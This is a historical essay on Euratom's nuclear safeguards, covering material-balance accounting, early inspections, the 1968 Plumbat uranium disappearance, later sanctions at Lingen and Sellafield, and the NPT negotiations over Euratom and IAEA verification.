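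These powers were better suited to dealing with a careless or dishonest company than with a government determined to cheat. National authorities still had to carry out any court order. Article 82 required the Commission to inform the Council, made up of the six governments, but not the outside supplier. Under Article 85 the Council could adapt the inspection procedures to new circumstances, but only unanimously, so any one government could block a change.

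#### The exclusion for defence

Article 84 forbids the Commission to apply safeguards differently depending on the material's intended use, but it exempts some defence material. Material intended for defence is exempt while it is undergoing special processing for that purpose, and afterwards while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Material still waiting for such processing remains under safeguards, even if its owner has openly declared it for weapons.

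American material could not lawfully enter that excluded area. Inspectors could not follow material once special processing had begun, so they had to detect an unlawful transfer before it happened or from the shipping plant's records. The most awkward case was a plant that did both civil and military work, where the operator could tell inspectors that an unexplained quantity of material had gone to the part they could not see.

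### A material balance

Euratom relied mainly on material accountancy to detect losses. Suppose that a fuel factory starts the month with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 190. Its records should then show:

1,000 + 200 − 190 = 1,010 kilograms

At the end of the month, the inspector weighs and samples the stock and finds 1,007 kilograms. The 3-kilogram difference between the records and the measurement is the material unaccounted for.

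The 3-kilogram difference can arise without theft. Some of the uranium may be stuck in pipes or filters, or may have left in scrap and waste that the operator measured poorly. A clerk may have copied a weight wrongly. All four figures also come from measurements, each of which has some error.

To judge the difference, the inspector compares it with the error to expect in the whole balance. If the four measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, the errors are about 2.0 kilograms on the opening stock, 0.4 on receipts, 0.38 on shipments and 2.01 on the closing stock. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

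√(2.0² + 0.4² + 0.38² + 2.01²) ≈ 2.9 kilograms

A difference of 3 kilograms is then quite ordinary. But if the factory can measure to 0.05 per cent, the combined error falls to about 0.7 kilograms. Three kilograms is more than four times that, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The inspector would normally begin with the easiest checks. He would go over the arithmetic and compare each receipt with the sender's figure for the same shipment. He would also count the containers, look for broken seals and check whether the operator had recorded all the scrap and waste. Then he could recalibrate the scales, reweigh some of the stock and send fresh samples to a laboratory. If the operator still could not explain the loss, the inspector would report it to the Commission, which would decide whether there had been an infringement.

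He also looks at earlier months, because a thief who knows the measurement error can take slightly less than that each time. Suppose 3 kilograms go missing every month for a year, with the measurement error still at 0.2 per cent. No single month looks suspicious, but the total loss is 36 kilograms. Each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so the errors in between cancel. The expected error for the whole year is therefore only about 3.5 kilograms, which makes the loss easy to detect.

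The danger posed by missing material depends greatly on what it is. Three kilograms of uranium enriched to 3 per cent contain 90 grams of uranium-235, which is no use for a bomb. Three kilograms of plutonium would be half the amount in the Nagasaki weapon. A margin of error that would be harmless in a factory making power-station fuel could therefore hide a dangerous loss of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

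A material balance also cannot reveal plutonium made from undeclared uranium, because that uranium never entered the accounts. Inspectors therefore use the reactor's declared design and power to estimate how much plutonium it could have made, and they watch what goes in and out.

### The first inspections

The Commission set rules for declarations and accounts before it sent out inspectors. Euratom's *Fifth General Report on the Activities of the Community* (1962) describes three regulations that the Commission brought into effect in 1959 and 1960. Regulation 7 specified which technical characteristics operators had to declare, Regulation 8 required regular accounts of stocks and movements of nuclear material, and Regulation 9 dealt with the concentration of ores. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) still requires operators to declare their plants'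 basic technical characteristics.

By the end of February 1962, the Commission had technical declarations from 83 installations. France had 35 of them, West Germany 18, Italy 14, Belgium 13 and the Netherlands 3. Forty-seven were reactors, including research reactors and assemblies too small to sustain a chain reaction. The rest were fifteen laboratories, thirteen plants that made fuel or fuel elements, seven that produced uranium concentrates and one reprocessing plant.

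The accounts covered more sites, because mines also had to submit them. At the end of 1961, 44 enterprises were sending monthly balances and inventories for 86 installations, and 10 more were reporting quarterly on 40 mines. That year the Commission also received 239 declarations of imports and exports, including 72 for imports of enriched uranium, plutonium and similar materials.

It could check some of these figures against supply contracts. Euratom's Supply Agency has an exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear material in the Community, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015) explains. To hide a delivery from the inspectors, a company would therefore also have had to keep it out of the Agency's records or have the contract show a different amount.

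Euratom began inspections in May 1960 and had carried out twenty-three by the spring of 1962, ten at industrial plants and thirteen at research installations, or about one a month. Even if every inspection had been at a different installation, most of the plants in the accounting system would have gone almost two years without a visit.

The IAEA's rules from the same period offer a rough comparison. They allowed up to six inspections a year for the largest reactors they covered and, according to the IAEA, at most one for a small research reactor with highly enriched fuel. These were upper limits, and the IAEA had hardly begun to inspect. But inspecting just the reactors under Euratom once a year each would have required roughly three times as many inspections as Euratom carried out.

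Euratom had reasons to start slowly. Many installations held little material, and inspectors spent part of their visits completing declarations that operators had filled in badly. Euratom's 1,977 employees in March 1962 included the staff of its research centres, and a handful of inspectors could have carried out one visit a month. In 2016, by comparison, more than 130 inspectors made 1,167 inspections. The early visits helped establish reliable accounts, but they were too infrequent to deter a government that had planned a diversion carefully.

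At the end of 1961 the inspectors visited Euratom's own Joint Research Centre for the first time, using the same procedure as at other sites. The Commission was now both operator and inspector. It had not exempted itself from inspection, but an outsider would reasonably have wanted someone else to inspect the site as well.

#### Trouble over military plants

According to Euratom, companies throughout the Community had met their obligations, and several national authorities had helped considerably. Difficulties arose at a few plants that mainly produced fissile material for defence. The Commission drafted a special accounting rule for these plants and planned to submit it to the Council for approval.

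The report did not name a country, but France was the only one of the six with a weapons programme. By the end of its second year of inspections, Euratom was therefore already having to negotiate access to information with France, the member with the most to hide. France had not necessarily broken the treaty, because the dispute was about where the Article 84 exclusion began. But the Council of Ministers, which included France, would have to approve the rule on how much France had to tell the inspectors.

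#### What the Americans saw

In its June 1960 briefing for Congress, the State Department called Euratom's reporting system "full and satisfactory" and said that multinational inspection was now operating. The reporting regulations were in effect by then, so the first claim had some basis. But the inspectors had been at work for about a month, and the department could hardly have known how well they would perform.

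Euratom's contact with the AEC in 1961 appears to have been mostly technical. Euratom reported further exchanges of views with the Americans, from which it hoped to learn how they controlled nuclear material at home. It also continued to approve in advance any project that used equipment or material imported under the agreement, as Annex B required. Its chapter on safeguards mentions neither joint inspections nor American recounts of a plant's stock.

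The exchanges may well have improved Euratom's accounting. But domestic controls rest on the assumption that the government is honest, so experience with them was less useful against diversion by a member state. If the 1961 contacts were typical, the United States was advising Euratom more than auditing it, and relying on trust more than the wording of Article XII suggests.

#### Few reactors to inspect

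Euratom's inspectors also had far less American fuel to track than the negotiators had expected. Only the Italian SENN project was in the 1963 phase. For the places that Congress had allowed until 1965, the State Department saw two leading candidates, a Franco-Belgian plant and a project from a group of Stuttgart utilities that had signed a first design contract with an American company.

The programme produced three power stations, with about two-thirds of the planned capacity in total. SENN's plant on the Garigliano river first supplied the Italian grid on 23 January 1964, three weeks after the original deadline. The Franco-Belgian plant was built at Chooz in the Ardennes, and a plant at Gundremmingen in Bavaria replaced the Stuttgart project. At the end of 1964, the builders of these two plants expected the reactors to start up in 1966, which was also past their deadline.

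Until then, the quantities were tiny. In the year to March 1962, the Supply Agency signed six contracts to import about 38 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium and one kilogram of plutonium for the joint research programme. The inspectorate was therefore learning its work on research reactors and fuel factories, and its record from these years is little evidence of how it would have managed the thousand tonnes of uranium in the original plan. The Commission still wanted the fuel and negotiated a five-year option on whatever remained of the 30,000 kilograms.

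## The uranium that vanished in 1968 and other tests of Euratom inspection

On 17 November 1968 a small freighter, the Scheersberg A, left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate. When it next entered port, in Turkey on 2 December, its hold was empty. This was the largest known loss of nuclear material under Euratom's supervision, and it involved neither a power station nor American fuel. Euratom called it the Plumbat affair, after the word stencilled on the drums.

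Uranium concentrate, or yellowcake, is natural uranium that a mill has refined from ore into a powder. Nobody can make a bomb from it directly, but Israel, the suspected destination, had a reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert that ran on natural uranium and could turn some of it into plutonium without enrichment. Two hundred tonnes would probably have fuelled the reactor for several years.

### How the buyer passed Euratom's checks

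In March 1968, Asmara Chemie, a small firm in Wiesbaden that sold industrial soaps and decontamination kits, ordered uranium from the Société Générale des Minerais in Brussels. The Société held a stock of uranium from the Congo and was having trouble selling it. Asmara claimed to need the uranium as a catalyst for making petrochemicals. The Société had never heard of Asmara, so it checked that the money was in a Zurich bank. It did not see Asmara's premises, a few cramped rooms off a courtyard, because Asmara's manager held the final negotiations at his home.

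Asmara first proposed to have the uranium treated in Casablanca. The seller warned that the Commission would have to approve even a temporary export, and that approval would be slow. Asmara avoided this stricter procedure by instead naming a processor in Milan, a struggling paint and dye company called SAICA. The uranium would now travel between member countries, and the seller did not think that a sea voyage between them counted as an export.

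Euratom still had to approve the contract. Its supply staff handled this rather than its inspectors, who were then moving to Luxembourg. The responsible official, a lawyer with no nuclear training, talked informally to the seller and said he would like a letter from Asmara confirming the details. He also asked Euratom's technical staff whether uranium could serve as a catalyst. It could, and the Dutch government had recently bought some for that purpose. Euratom approved the contract on 30 October. Nobody there had checked whether Asmara had a factory or whether SAICA could process 200 tonnes of uranium.

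Euratom therefore failed in screening the buyer before the shipment. It had judged the declared use plausible, but a visit to either company would probably have exposed the plot. The Supply Agency's records were supposed to make it hard to hide a delivery from the inspectors, but Asmara had no need to hide this one, because a genuine contract approved by Euratom made the shipment look lawful.

The ship belonged to a Liberian company that its backers had set up in Zurich that August. A new captain and half the usual number of sailors took it out of Antwerp, and someone later tore the relevant pages out of the log. According to most accounts, the crew transferred the drums to an Israeli vessel somewhere between Cyprus and Turkey. Israel denied any involvement. In 1973 an Israeli agent under arrest in Norway told the police that he had owned the ship and that it had carried the uranium to Israel.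 He later denied confessing. The case against Israel is strong but circumstantial, and no government has published proof.

### What Euratom knew, and whom it told

Euratom did notice the loss. According to TIME's *Uranium* (1977), Euratom made a routine inquiry to SAICA two months after the ship sailed, learned that nothing had arrived and began to investigate. By other accounts, SAICA left Euratom's letters unanswered, Euratom blamed the Italian post, and seven months passed before it was sure. The accounting system did work in that a shipment with no matching receipt eventually drew attention. But the uranium had taken only about two weeks to disappear and had been out of reach since early December, so even a two-month delay was far too long.

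Asmara told Euratom's director of safeguards, Enrico Jacchia, that it had bought the uranium for a client, who had changed his mind about the destination. When Jacchia asked who the client was, a law firm in Bonn replied that the name was commercially confidential. Euratom had no police powers, so it turned to the police of West Germany, Belgium and Italy and, as TIME reported, to Western security services. The West German investigation began in 1969 and soon stopped abruptly, without explanation. Euratom is not known to have imposed any sanction on Asmara. The heaviest one available, taking away a company's nuclear material, would have achieved nothing once the uranium had gone.

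At the end of 1969 the case reached the members of the European Commission, which had taken over the Euratom Commission's work in 1967. They met in secret, closed the file and kept the loss quiet. A Community official later said publicity would have made their security rules look a little ridiculous. They may also have had a more respectable motive, since they could not prove who had taken the uranium and accusing Israel would have had diplomatic consequences, but they could have announced the loss without naming a culprit.

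Some American officials knew about the missing uranium while the loss was still secret. TIME reported that they had received Euratom's report calmly because yellowcake is far from being bomb material. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Committee May Probe Missing Cargo of Uranium* reported that an unnamed CIA official admitted in 1977 that the agency had also known, but had lost interest because neither the ship nor the cargo was American. James Schlesinger, who had run both the AEC and the CIA since the loss, told the same news agency that he had never heard of it. If he was telling the truth, the information had not been widely shared in Washington.

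The State Department's spokesman made a similar point about the cargo, which contained no American material. The 1958 guarantees therefore did not cover it, and Euratom had broken no promise to the United States by losing it. But for a supplier relying on Euratom, the origin of the uranium mattered less than how Euratom had handled the case. The people who approved the sale worked for the same institution that would have had to report a loss of American fuel.

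The public learned of the affair at the end of April 1977, more than eight years after the ship sailed. Paul Leventhal, a former lawyer for the US Senate committee that dealt with nuclear exports, described it at a conference in Salzburg. He said the ship had reappeared "with a new name, a new registry, a new crew and no uranium". The disclosure came from a leak by a Euratom official to a Senate lawyer. Early reports were unreliable on details. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, for example, gave the cargo as 20 tons.

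The Socialist Group in the European Parliament demanded an explanation of the loss of 200 tonnes, and Brunner replied on 10 May in *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission* (1977). In July a British member of parliament, Warren, asked his government to find out whether any other material was missing in the Community (Hansard, 1977). Once people knew that the Commission had concealed one loss for eight years, they could no longer take its silence as evidence that there had been no others.

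The Commission had by then tightened its rules. In 1976 it replaced its early regulations with a new one, citing, among other reasons, experience with the transport and trade of nuclear materials. That experience very likely included Plumbat.

Plumbat is better evidence about Euratom's candour than about how its inspectors compared with the IAEA's, who might also have missed the ship. Under the standard agreement that the IAEA adopted in the early 1970s, full inspection starts only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, which yellowcake is not.

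### Advanced Nuclear Fuels, 1990

Euratom treated a much smaller mistake far more severely in 1990. Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a Siemens-owned company that made power-reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany, accidentally sent enriched uranium to the United States. The shipment was 130 kilograms, according to a question in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1991). Power-reactor fuel contains at most about 5 per cent uranium-235, so the shipment would have held no more than 6.5 kilograms of it, far too dilute for a weapon.

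The accidental shipment of 130 kilograms of enriched uranium showed that the plant's records were not a reliable account of what was in the building, so an inspector who relied on them could miss a theft of the same size. In August 1990 the Commission placed the company under administration, its second most severe sanction, even though the company belonged to one of Germany's largest industrial groups. The company challenged the decision, but the Court of Justice dismissed the case in January 1993.

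The ruling confirmed that the Commission could interfere in the running of a private company because of its nuclear accounts. A supplier with only bilateral inspection rights could have complained to the West German government or stopped deliveries, but could not have put anyone in charge of the plant.

The case also suited Euratom's powers unusually well. The company wanted to stay in business and had a factory and a reputation to protect, so a sanction could hurt it, whereas Asmara had no nuclear business to lose. The uranium from Lingen had gone to a friendly country, where the recipients had no reason to hide it.

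Other member governments showed little interest in discussing the matter. Flynn, the British MP who asked about the shipment, also asked what it implied for Euratom's safeguards in Britain. The minister answered that it was not for his government to comment. This single parliamentary answer is weak evidence against the hope that members of a regional system will press each other in public.

### Sellafield, 2002 to 2006

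The Sellafield site in north-west England posed a different problem, because no one suspected that the material had left. Spent fuel had been accumulating there for decades. In one old storage pond, murky water and high radiation kept inspectors from checking what lay at the bottom against the declared inventory. At best, they could watch what went in and out.

According to a summary by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Commission acknowledged problems with monitoring at Sellafield and a large amount of unaccounted-for material at a French plant at Cadarache in its report on inspections in 2002. The Commission also stated that investigations had found no misuse of nuclear material and that the operators were taking the necessary corrective action.

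At Sellafield this was evidently not enough. In March 2004 the Commission gave the British government until 1 June to produce a plan for cleaning up the spent fuel so that inspectors could verify it. The Commission was making this demand of a large member state with nuclear weapons, but it asked only for a plan by that date because emptying the pond would take many years.

In February 2006 the Commission found that the operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, had broken rules on reporting and on access to certain facilities. It issued a warning, the lightest of the four sanctions.

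The Lingen fuel factory temporarily lost control of its own management after one shipping error, while the operator of one of Europe's largest plutonium sites received a warning for failing to report properly and to give inspectors adequate access. There may have been good reasons for this difference. An outside administrator could improve the paperwork at Lingen in a few months but could not have made a radioactive pond safe to inspect, and the same danger would have made it impossible to withdraw the material. Still, the most serious sanctions are hard to use against sites that are too large and too dangerous to close, and those sites hold the most plutonium.

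Euratom had also been slow. Its inspectors had worked at Britain's civil nuclear sites since 1973 (Sudakovova, 2019, *BREXATOM*), so they had three decades before the 2004 deadline to insist on a pond they could inspect.

### Discipline and embarrassment

These cases support two different views of a regional inspectorate. One is that it is stricter than an outsider could be, because it has legal powers over companies and can use them without starting an international dispute. Lingen is good evidence for this view, and Sellafield is weaker evidence. Plumbat is strong evidence for the other view, that the inspectorate has a stake in the group's reputation and keeps quiet when disclosure would hurt it.

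The Commission's public action at Lingen and Sellafield is easier to reconcile with its secrecy over the 1968 case if we consider who made the mistake. At Lingen and Sellafield the operator was at fault, and acting in public showed that the Commission was doing its job. In 1968 the Commission's own staff had approved the fraudulent sale. An inspectorate can be strict with companies while being secretive about itself. A supplier that wants to rely on an inspectorate needs to know how open it is about its own conduct as well as how strict it is with companies, and public sanctions only show how strict it is.

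The Commission may have become more open over time. By the 1980s it was working alongside IAEA inspectors in most member countries, and national parliaments had begun to ask questions. In 1987 a scandal broke over Transnuklear, a West German nuclear transport company. Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate*, a campaign group's account, describes embezzlement at the company and the discovery of plutonium and other dangerous waste in thousands of drums. According to Hansard, a British minister, Lynda Chalker, told parliament that a joint inspection by Euratom and the IAEA had found no evidence that Euratom's safeguards had failed. The finding is more credible than one by Euratom alone would have been, though the IAEA had also been inspecting in West Germany and had its own reputation to protect.

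In April 1988 Euratom's safeguards director, Wilhelm Gmelin, told a parliamentary inquiry into the same scandal about three cases in which users had broken the rules on declared use. The inspectorate had evidently found violations of its treaty's central rule, but a member of the British parliament was still trying to learn where they had happened. Hansard (1988) records a British minister's assurance that none of them concerned material in Britain.

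Britain had a similar argument over its Dounreay site in Scotland, where in December 1991 the operator announced an apparent loss of uranium-235 and attributed it to an accounting error. The Northern European Nuclear Information Group's *Dounreay's `lost' Uranium* (1992) disputed this account and cited evidence of concern at Euratom. The group was campaigning against the plant, so its interpretation calls for caution. But if it was right about Euratom's concern, the inspectors had seen a problem that the operator played down in public.

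Outside governments worried most that a member state might divert material for a weapon with the help of its own officials. None of these cases tested whether Euratom inspection would catch that. Asmara was a private buyer apparently acting for a country outside the Community. The error at Lingen was accidental. The British government owned the company that ran Sellafield, but Britain already had nuclear weapons and a separate military programme, so it had little reason to take plutonium from a civil pond.

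No member government is known to have diverted material, which is some comfort, but that may only mean that none tried. It does not show that Euratom would have caught one. Plumbat suggests how difficult that could have been, because Euratom depended on national police to pursue Asmara and could do nothing when the West German inquiry stopped. No evidence shows that Bonn was protecting the buyers, but if it had been, Euratom would have been asking the guilty government to investigate itself.

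## The dispute over whether Euratom inspection could satisfy the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Before the uranium vanished in 1968, Soviet diplomats had already raised the problem of a guilty government investigating itself, and they had West Germany in mind. They were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with the Americans, under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. West Germany and Italy wanted Euratom to check that countries kept this promise, while the Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to do it.

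### The exemption of the early 1960s

By then the United States had begun to replace its own inspectors with the IAEA's, though not in Euratom countries. On 10 October 1962 American officials in Brussels described a policy under study to Euratom's safeguards director, van Helmont, and his colleagues. According to the memorandum of their talk in the U.S. Department of State's *IAEA Safeguards* (1962), a country that received American nuclear material or equipment would have to accept IAEA safeguards on whatever the Agency's system could then cover. As the Agency extended its system to larger plants, the country would have to consult about including them. The Americans did not intend to apply the policy to Euratom, its members or certain other countries such as Britain.

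American officials defended the policy partly by arguing that bilateral inspection reassured only the supplier, whereas international inspection reassured the world at large. This argument was awkward for Euratom, because its inspections had much the same limitation as bilateral ones. They might satisfy Washington and the six members, but other governments had no part in them.

Van Helmont was unsure that the IAEA could carry out the inspections, because its inspectors would have to travel from Vienna to plants all over the world and might lack experience. An American replied that American inspectors had the same travel problem and that the United States was training people for the Agency. Euratom did not have much more experience, since it had started inspecting only in 1960.

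The Americans also asked what would happen if a country such as Norway accepted IAEA safeguards and then joined Euratom. Foch, of Euratom's external relations staff, expected political difficulties and suggested exempting potential members as well. Both sides agreed that it might be hard to decide which countries were potential members. The United States later transferred its bilateral safeguards outside Euratom to the IAEA, beginning with Japan in 1963, and Euratom kept its exemption.

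### "Equivalent" safeguards

In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, urged President Johnson to try much harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, including by treaty. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), had suggested terms for such a treaty in May 1964. According to the internal history in the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), he proposed that countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities.

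The draft the United States presented at the Geneva disarmament conference in August 1965 asked for much less. Article III required each party only to cooperate in facilitating "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards". George Bunn, ACDA's general counsel and one of the negotiators, gives the text in his memoir. In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, Bunn (2006) explains that the Americans kept it vague because they could not get their allies to agree on anything firmer. The word "equivalent" left room for Euratom, but the draft did not define equivalence or specify who would judge it.

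The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France, which already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy objected that some IAEA inspectors might be Soviet, an objection Dulles had also raised in 1958. According to Bunn, both countries were also unsure whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. Belgium and the Netherlands were more willing to accept some outside inspection. Hughes (1967) reported to the acting secretary of state, in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, that in April 1967 the Soviets were still demanding that Article III mention only the IAEA.

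### The bookkeeper and the auditor

Bunn credits ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, with a possible compromise. Euratom's inspectors would do the basic inspection, and the IAEA would periodically check their work to verify that the system was adequate. The arrangement resembled a company whose bookkeepers maintain its accounts from day to day while an outside accountant occasionally checks that the accounts are reliable.

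The analogy was not exact. Plant operators already kept the books and Euratom checked them, so Euratom was more like a company's internal audit department. The analogy also left open whether the outside auditor, the International Atomic Energy Agency, could enter the plants and count the nuclear material.

If Euratom reports that a fuel factory holds 1,007 kilograms of uranium, an IAEA official who only reads the report can check the arithmetic and the method, but he cannot tell whether a Euratom inspector has agreed to record uranium that is not there. To find out, he would have to visit the factory, choose some containers himself and weigh them. If the factory were in West Germany, the government would have to admit IAEA inspectors, whom it wanted to keep out.

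The compromise failed to win over either side at first. When the Americans raised it informally with experts from the Euratom countries, some were interested but others were opposed, and the West German and Italian governments did not change their positions. The Soviets had the opposite worry, that the IAEA would check only paperwork. In November 1967 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained to the American ambassador about verification "en famille". He pointed out that the United States had refused to rely on paper checks when the Soviets proposed cuts in military budgets. The ambassador answered that several countries took part in Euratom inspection, whereas each country would have verified its own budget cuts. This did not persuade Gromyko, because the Soviet Union was not one of the countries taking part.

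In March 1967 Secretary of State Dean Rusk decided to seek a treaty article that allowed for IAEA verification of Euratom's safeguards. Fisher himself told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that this would be a mistake. Myron Kratzer, an AEC official, had just returned from West Germany convinced that Bonn could accept ordinary IAEA safeguards if Washington met some of its objections. He thought it would help to promise the Germans in writing that they could refuse Soviet inspectors. A memorandum prepared for the president also warned that Moscow might reject a verification clause because it seemed to endorse Euratom.

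The Soviets rejected the American draft over verification. On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented a draft treaty in Geneva with Article III, the inspection article, left blank. Bunn dates this draft to 1966, but the ACDA history supports the August 1967 date.

### A formula that did not name Euratom

Bunn and a colleague were by then holding informal talks with two members of the Soviet delegation. Both sides' instructions made agreement impossible, so the four worked out a text without authority from their governments. Bunn's draft borrowed from the Latin American treaty on a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the IAEA's safeguards rules and earlier American proposals. It also used a phrase that Bunn attributes to Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation, which would allow countries to accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states".

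A later part of the ACDA history, released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), names the Soviet participants as Antyasov and Shustov. Timerbaev may have suggested the phrase outside the meetings, but the history does not confirm this. According to the history, the Soviets would not accept a reference to other safeguards systems or the word "multilateral", but they understood that Euratom could make an agreement with the IAEA on behalf of its members. The phrase was useful because it allowed this without naming Euratom.

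According to Bunn, each delegation then reported the text to its capital as the other side's draft. Foster privately told Rusk what had really happened. On 1 September the Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, formally offered the text, and the ACDA history calls it the "Soviet compromise".

The draft still required countries without nuclear weapons to accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", now for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that they kept their treaty obligations. Foster thought the draft was the best compromise available and would let the IAEA verify Euratom's system.

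The Germans were not persuaded. They argued that "together with other States" described a group of governments, whereas Euratom was a supranational body. They also thought the text would let Euratom negotiate only about how to apply IAEA safeguards, not about carrying out its own verification. Italy complained that the draft did not recognise Euratom and the IAEA as equivalent.

The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, then told the Americans that Euratom could not act without French participation, and France did not intend to sign the treaty. The American delegation in Geneva saw little point in winning Euratom an option it could not use. But a senior French nuclear official told the American representative in Vienna that France would not object to an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA once others had signed, so the French position may have been less firm than Couve suggested.

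### The argument over equivalence

The European Commission took the 1958 agreement as its model. In September 1967 it told the member governments that the Community could not let the IAEA verify Euratom's safeguards more closely than the United States did for US-supplied material. In October it suggested that the IAEA use "mutually approved scientific methods" to verify that Euratom's controls were effective and equivalent to the IAEA's own. The United States and Euratom had used the same phrase in 1958 to answer the charge of self-inspection.

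ACDA saw almost no chance of agreement on the September terms. The United States had accepted them because it was a friendly supplier that wanted Euratom to succeed and could limit or stop its deliveries. The Soviet Union had no such interest in Euratom's success and no such leverage over it.

There was still a serious case for relying on Euratom. It had a working inspectorate, and Fisher expected the IAEA to depend heavily on it because the treaty would greatly increase the Agency's workload. Euratom also had legal access to places that member governments did not control. Foster told Roshchin that Euratom owned the material used for peaceful purposes in the Community and that national officials could not inspect four of its facilities without its consent. Unlike the IAEA, Euratom could also punish companies, through its sanctions and the Court of Justice.

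Euratom's defenders also pointed out that Euratom inspected civil material in France, whereas the treaty would not require any inspection in a country with nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy feared that if the IAEA displaced Euratom, France would escape inspection altogether. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, thought France would then attract nuclear investment from its neighbours. Assistant Secretary of State John Leddy doubted this, but the concern about losing inspection in France was reasonable whether or not investors moved.

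The Soviet Union argued mainly that the inspector should not answer to any of Euratom's members. Euratom's skill and legal powers were good reasons to expect it to catch a dishonest company, but Moscow wanted to know whether it would expose the West German government. The ambassador in Moscow argued that the other members would want to be sure there were no loopholes. This was probably Euratom's best answer, but it could not reassure a government that distrusted the whole group.

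ACDA had a similar view of what inspection was for. When a State Department official suggested leaving compulsory safeguards out of the treaty, the agency replied that countries needed assurance about their rivals. Egypt, for example, would keep suspecting Israel unless someone inspected Israeli facilities. By that standard, inspectors drawn only from friendly countries are of limited use, however competent they are.

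Both sides could appeal to equal treatment. Sterling Cole had warned in 1958 that other regions would demand whatever Euratom got, and Fisher now expected most countries outside Euratom to side with the Soviet Union. But the Germans and Italians could complain that the Soviet Union was demanding inspection of their civil industries while refusing any inspection of its own. Samuel De Palma, one of the American negotiators, told a Soviet colleague that this left Moscow in a poor position to insist.

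The United States also had its own reason to reject a complete exemption. In November Fisher read a German memorandum as barring all IAEA inspectors from the Euratom area. He objected that this would rule out later agreements that needed inspection there, including an American proposal to stop producing material for weapons. He thought the West would be telling the world that it was blocking nuclear arms control because it refused inspection.

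### The deadline and the fuel supply

The September draft also required countries to begin negotiating with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and their agreements to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The allies worried about a "guillotine", meaning that IAEA safeguards would apply automatically if Euratom and the Agency failed to agree within those two years. Under such a rule, the Agency could have refused every compromise and waited for the deadline.

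Diplomats disagreed over whether the draft contained such a guillotine. The Italians thought it did. The British found one in the earlier American draft but not in the Soviet one. The Germans were less worried about the date than about having to accept IAEA safeguards at all. The Americans maintained that the IAEA could not apply its safeguards in Euratom countries until the two organisations had reached an agreement.

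If the talks with the IAEA had failed, the United States might also have had to stop supplying its Euratom customers. The draft treaty prohibited anyone from supplying nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the treaty's safeguards applied to the material. Belgium asked for a specific assurance that it would still receive fuel if the talks failed. The Americans said only that they expected the talks to succeed and saw no conflict with their existing commitments. They also prepared an oral statement for Schaetzel, who had drafted much of the case for Euratom in 1958 and was now an ambassador in Brussels. If asked, he could say that the United States would not return to bilateral safeguards.

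On 24 October the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed on the terms they needed:

- safeguards on nuclear material rather than on facilities;
- an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA;
- IAEA verification of Euratom's own safeguards;
- continued supply until that agreement was ready;
- no deadline or other provision that would weaken Euratom's position in the talks.

The five also had protection that did not depend on the wording. The two years would start only when the treaty came into force, which the American delegation thought would take about a year and a half. Any of the five could also refuse to ratify until Euratom had a satisfactory agreement, as American officials repeatedly pointed out to them. Washington wanted West Germany in the treaty more than almost any other country, so the threat of delay gave the five considerable leverage.

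### The last dispute over wording

On 2 November the Americans proposed a text that left out the phrase "IAEA safeguards". Each country would accept the safeguards set out in its own negotiated agreement with the Agency, which had to follow the Agency's Statute and safeguards system. Roshchin objected that nobody could tell what kind of safeguards would result.

A week later Roshchin suggested almost the same words in a different order. The American text required the agreement to accord with the IAEA's system, while his required the safeguards themselves to do so. The British thought the difference was mostly presentational and that the two sides were very close to agreement. Leddy thought the change would force Euratom to accept the IAEA's system as it stood and leave no room for verification. Rusk sided with Leddy, and Moscow then withdrew its support for Roshchin's version.

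On 2 December, Johnson tried to answer the complaint about discrimination by announcing that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Both offers would take effect only when the treaty's safeguards applied to other countries.

The United States offered to open its power stations to inspection to reassure German and Italian companies, which feared industrial espionage and did not want to bear a burden that their competitors escaped. Inspecting American stations would do nothing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because the United States already had them. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called the offer a significant step towards equality, but it did not settle the argument about Euratom. At a NATO meeting on 6 December, Italy still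 could not support any of the proposed texts, and West Germany wanted further assurances even about the American one.

### The text of 18 January 1968

On 15 January Roshchin asked whether the 2 November text was the best the Americans could offer. When Fisher confirmed that it was, Roshchin said the Soviet Union would accept it if the Americans formally stated that the resulting safeguards could only be IAEA safeguards. The Americans offered a milder statement that any agreement must enable the IAEA to provide "assurance that no diversion is taking place".

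Roshchin also tried to restore the "guillotine" deadline by stating that IAEA control would apply after two years. Fisher replied that Euratom's system would continue. Roshchin said his government had always wanted a single system but would not object if independent ones remained. On 18 January the two governments presented identical texts of the complete treaty.

American officials thought Moscow had given way because further delay put the treaty at risk. A conference of countries without nuclear weapons was due in August and might have reopened the whole text. The officials also believed the Soviets now cared about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons generally, not just about controlling West Germany.

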